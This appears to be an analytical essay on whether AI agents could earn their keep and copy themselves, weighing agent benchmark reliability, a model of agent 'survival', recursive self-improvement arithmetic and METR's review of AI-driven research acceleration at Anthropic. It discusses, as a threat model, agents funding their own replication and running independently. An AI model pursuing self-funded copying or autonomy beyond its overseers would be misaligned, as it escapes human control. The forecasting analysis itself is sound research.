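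If Astra's attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 95 per cent of tasks and all three times on only 24 per cent. Instead, it passed about half of the tasks every time and failed about a quarter every time, so another attempt might help on only the remaining quarter. This clustering makes failures easier to anticipate for somebody relying on one agent, but it is a problem for a population because every copy of Astra will fail the tasks that Astra always fails.

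An older test on Apple computers found a similar gap. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best combination of model and scaffold solved 85.2 per cent of tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6 per cent all four times. Much of the scaffold's advantage came from ready-made recipes for common chores, and the advantage disappeared on tasks without a recipe.

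ShellBench probably understates agents' reliability. An agent passed a task only if it met every criterion, including some that would not matter to many customers. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 of them failed only because the agent had not named the files it used. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, Astra's success rate rose from 62.5 to 74.7 per cent. The grader, another AI model, was also inconsistent. When it repeatedly graded 40 unchanged pieces of work, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Such inconsistency reduces the number of runs of three successes more than it affects the average.

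Cost varied far more than success rate among the leading models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4 per cent of attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, against $1.10 for Astra. If agents had to earn their own money, the cheaper model would leave them more to spend on copying themselves. In the population model, that could matter more than one percentage point of success.

None of these results gives a value for s, because a failed task is seldom fatal. If an agent did 20 ShellBench tasks a day at Astra's success rate, it would fail about 225 a month. Its probability of surviving the month would be at least 0.9 only if no more than about one in 2,100 of those failures were fatal.

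Failures of safety criteria are a closer guide. Astra had such failures in 9.4 per cent of runs, or about 56 a month at the same pace. One in 535 of those could be fatal. Many were omissions, such as a plan that ignored a child's school pickup, but others would cost a business money directly. On a task about freight charges, 40 per cent of attempts across all the models recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Whether such a payment is fatal depends on how much money the agent has left, so the same model's survival rate could be much higher in a month with good sales.

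## Would automated AI research close the gaps quickly?

Forecasters who see few remaining gaps expect AI to help close them. They argue that AI already speeds up AI research by writing code and running experiments, and that faster research will fix the remaining weaknesses in coherence, error recovery, learning and judgment. The improved agents would then do more of the next round of research and speed it up further, so gaps that might have taken people a decade to close could take a year or two.

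There is now fairly good evidence, from one company, that AI speeds up AI research. Far fewer people have examined whether faster research would give agents the skills they still lack to support themselves.

### When the loop would sustain itself

A technology that helps to improve itself doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

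In the basic loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the company's research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

x = c × e × r

Here c measures how much capability responds to better algorithms, e how much research effort responds to capability, and r how much algorithms eventually respond to research effort. If x is above 1, a 1 per cent gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of more than 1 per cent, and progress accelerates by itself. If x is below 1, each further gain is smaller than the last and the effect dies away.

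Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a c of about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if e is above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

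The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that even this is too high, since people probably overestimate their gains and engineering is only part of research. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

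A loop below the threshold can still speed things up a great deal. At 9 per cent a point, x is about 0.6, so each gain returns at six-tenths of its size, and the gains add up to

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

This simplification ignores delays, but it means a company could more than double its rate of progress and still depend on hiring people and buying chips to keep up the new pace. A reported doubling therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

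The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data. For a single company, this feedback is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues include such links in a fuller model, but they don't have the data to estimate them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether progress had sped up, whether AI was responsible, and whether anything would prevent a further speed-up. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staff numbers, and figures for how much code people merged and how much they spent on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

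METR, quoted by Zvi, concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence METR could publish was that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress matched that of the previous two.

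METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, because compute had not started growing faster. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

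AI contributed mostly by helping people. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. However, employees reported early signs of independent research by AI in several parts of the process.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant ones, but its view had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion.

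### What outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the published version, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, which they did. According to METR, much of that evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

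McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors are likely to welcome news that it is improving its models twice as fast.

METR's earlier behaviour suggests that it doesn't simply accept what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in November METR said Anthropic's public report from August had understated the acceleration. The August report put the speed-up at less than a factor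 of 2, and METR got 1.97 when it analysed the company's private numbers.

The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to take extra security measures once AI helps it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing for the share sale that it had reached that threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### Other explanations for the doubling

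METR cautions that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks.

The size of the speed-up depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but by a different method, pointing out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fitted well if progress after Mythos also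 ran at 1.63 times its earlier pace, which would mean a real but smaller acceleration.

The most troublesome alternative explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI assistance, sped up progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist noted this November that OpenAI's pace on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same gain arriving late. If so, each company sped up once and then continued at a steady new pace.

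The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without spending more on training runs.

METR's defenders say the index was never its main evidence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that it is only the part Anthropic did not redact, and METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and became convinced it was right. His check supports the speed-up more than its cause, since public scores can't distinguish AI assistance from a late gain in reinforcement learning. Outsiders have good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up, but they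 mostly have to trust METR that AI caused most of the speed-up.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI did cause the doubling, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must make up for compute, which grows no faster than before. Suppose algorithms and compute used to contribute one unit a year each. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from algorithms, a threefold speed-up. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

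Researchers also need computing for experiments. If progress on algorithms depends equally on labour and experiments, it is proportional to

√(labour × experiment computing)

so with the same computing, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares the result to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

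In Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even a twelvefold gain might not meet the condition that Cunningham and colleagues set. At 15 per cent a point, it would be enough only if the models had risen no more than about 18 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 had already gained 16, and the newer internal models that METR studied may have gained more than 18.

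Code output gives a lower estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A reader of Kwa's LessWrong post objected that agents let a team test more product ideas easily, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before.

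Researchers at OpenAI seem to think agents multiply their work by well under ten. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each remaining person's work by about 1 / 0.6, or 1.7. The multiplier could be higher if the researchers imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none. They may also have judged badly, but their answer is a useful check on the Slack polls because the question asked what they would give up.

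Naam thinks the feedback from AI agents to AI research is far weaker than benchmark results suggest, because benchmarks don't measure what agents contribute to improving AI. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents finish reliably by more than a hundredfold. He admits that a hundredfold error is only about seven doublings, but agents would make those up in a little over two years only if the length of real tasks they can finish grew as fast as the length of benchmark tasks. At OpenAI, it has not grown that fast.

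This doesn't refute METR's finding, because METR attributes the acceleration mostly to assistance. A researcher can give an agent ten tasks, throw away five bad results and still save a lot of time, but someone has to recognise which results are bad. As agents get cheaper and more numerous, the people who choose the experiments and judge the output become the scarce resource, one of the bottlenecks Cunningham and colleagues describe. Naam's objection is therefore stronger against the prediction that the loop will keep accelerating than against the doubling METR reported.

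### Forecasters who changed their minds

METR's report changed several well-known forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and has moved a long way towards expecting superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within one to two years. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within the next year. The AI Futures Project moved its dates for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

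Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before the METR report, that a feedback loop was probably not the cause of Anthropic's gains. He suggested that the company might have been catching up or made one unusually large training run. He has since extrapolated Anthropic's figures and finds that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

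Zvi barely changed his mind because he had already expected something like this. He was surprised that so many others were surprised, including METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Nearly all of these revisions are responses to the same report, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Cotra works for METR, but she did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

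### Which skills faster research would reach

Cunningham and colleagues show why faster AI research might not speed up progress on everything, although most forecasts assume that it does. A loop in which AI improves AI needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, which they call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the wider economy, might improve much more slowly. Progress on narrow capabilities can also stall. If AI can improve only a process that accounts for half of the cost of training a model, then even cutting that half to nothing would only halve the total cost.

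Research projects have a similar limit. Suppose that closing a skill gap would take a team nine months of engineering and three months of waiting for results from the world. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes

9 / 10 + 3 = 3.9 months

instead of 12. With three months of engineering and nine of waiting, it takes 9.3 months, which is hardly faster at all. How much automated research would help with each of the four skills depends mostly on how its development divides between engineering and waiting.

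Progress on error recovery is probably the easiest to speed up, at least in software. Research agents could create thousands of faulty situations, save the state after each error, and use tests to check whether another agent repaired it, all without waiting for feedback from customers. Silent errors outside software, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, would remain difficult because an agent first has to know what the right outcome would have been. Companies could simulate some of these too, but a simulated supplier would complain only in the cases its designers had programmed.

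Long-horizon coherence looks like an engineering problem that takes a lot of computing to solve. Froger and colleagues improved agents by training them on sequences of jobs that share files and memory, and research agents could write many more such sequences. But each long run gives an agent little to learn from, and if a job takes ten times as much computing, the same supply allows only a tenth as many attempts. Computing is already scarce in research, and additional research agents would have to share it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other training that never directly reached a product.

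Continual learning requires both better note-keeping and learning in the weights. Automated research should improve note-keeping quickly, since a single instruction about what to store made a large difference on the Continual-ARC puzzles. Learning in the weights may need a new kind of architecture or training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help least with this kind of research, because checking whether a new architecture works takes far more resources than checking whether a program runs faster. Small experiments can also mislead, since some improvements help only in very large models.

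They also describe a much better outcome. An AI system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights while it works. Agents could then learn a trade by practising it, and progress in narrow skills would quickly spread to broad ones. Cotra's longer forecast relies on a discovery roughly like this. The possibility of such a discovery is the best reason to expect automated research to close all four gaps, but nobody knows how likely it is.

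Faster engineering would probably improve agents' judgment less than their other skills, because adding programmers doesn't make customers respond to a business decision any sooner. Records of good decisions with known results are also scarce, so progress would depend heavily on whether companies can build reliable AI graders.

The research loop also needs judgment. METR's staff found little or no value in the evaluations that models designed in a study by Kinniment and colleagues, and agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues kept following a bad direction for days. If a lack of research taste is holding back automated research, the loop has to produce an ability it needs to keep going.

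People can work around poor research taste by trying many ideas and keeping the ones that work. An Anthropic researcher told METR that staff had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time to see which worked. This approach works when an experiment shows within hours whether an idea is good. It works much less well for questions like whether a new training method will make agents wiser in their third month of running a business.

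The four skills are not equally important for every agent. An agent that sold small programming jobs would depend mostly on coherence, recovery and good notes, the skills for which engineering matters most. If the loop keeps getting stronger, such an agent could become technically able to support itself well before agents have the judgment to run a shop or switch to a new trade. It would still have to find customers and open a bank account, and faster AI research would not shorten the bank's identity check. AI companies would also have such agents first, inside their own systems, since Anthropic's best models in METR's study were not available to the public.

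### What the coming year would have to show

If the loop is becoming self-sustaining, the pace has to keep rising. dprkay puts the recent trend on AECI at about 29 points a year. If there was a single lasting speed-up, as nostalgebraist suggests, AECI would rise about 29 more points by next autumn. If the pace doubled again halfway through the year, it would rise about 44. We should be able to tell these outcomes apart, although a jump from one unusually large model could blur the difference.

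A rising pace of progress would not be enough evidence by itself, because companies are also buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With those figures, outsiders could estimate whether research productivity rises by more than 15 per cent for each point on the index. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace within weeks. That analysis would be most useful if it included these figures.

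AI would also have to start making major contributions to training without a person choosing the direction. METR found that this had not happened by October. Until it does, the number of good human researchers will limit the loop.

The most important evidence on self-sustaining agents would come from skills that AECI doesn't measure. If AECI rose by 30 or 40 points while agents got no better at designing useful research, learning from a long run of jobs or recovering unaided from silent errors, progress would have accelerated, but only in some skills. If the unmeasured skills improved too, the forecasters would have good grounds for treating faster AI research as a way to close all the gaps. People could also slow AI research before the answer is clear. At least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and in September Anthropic's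 chief executive called for a slower pace.
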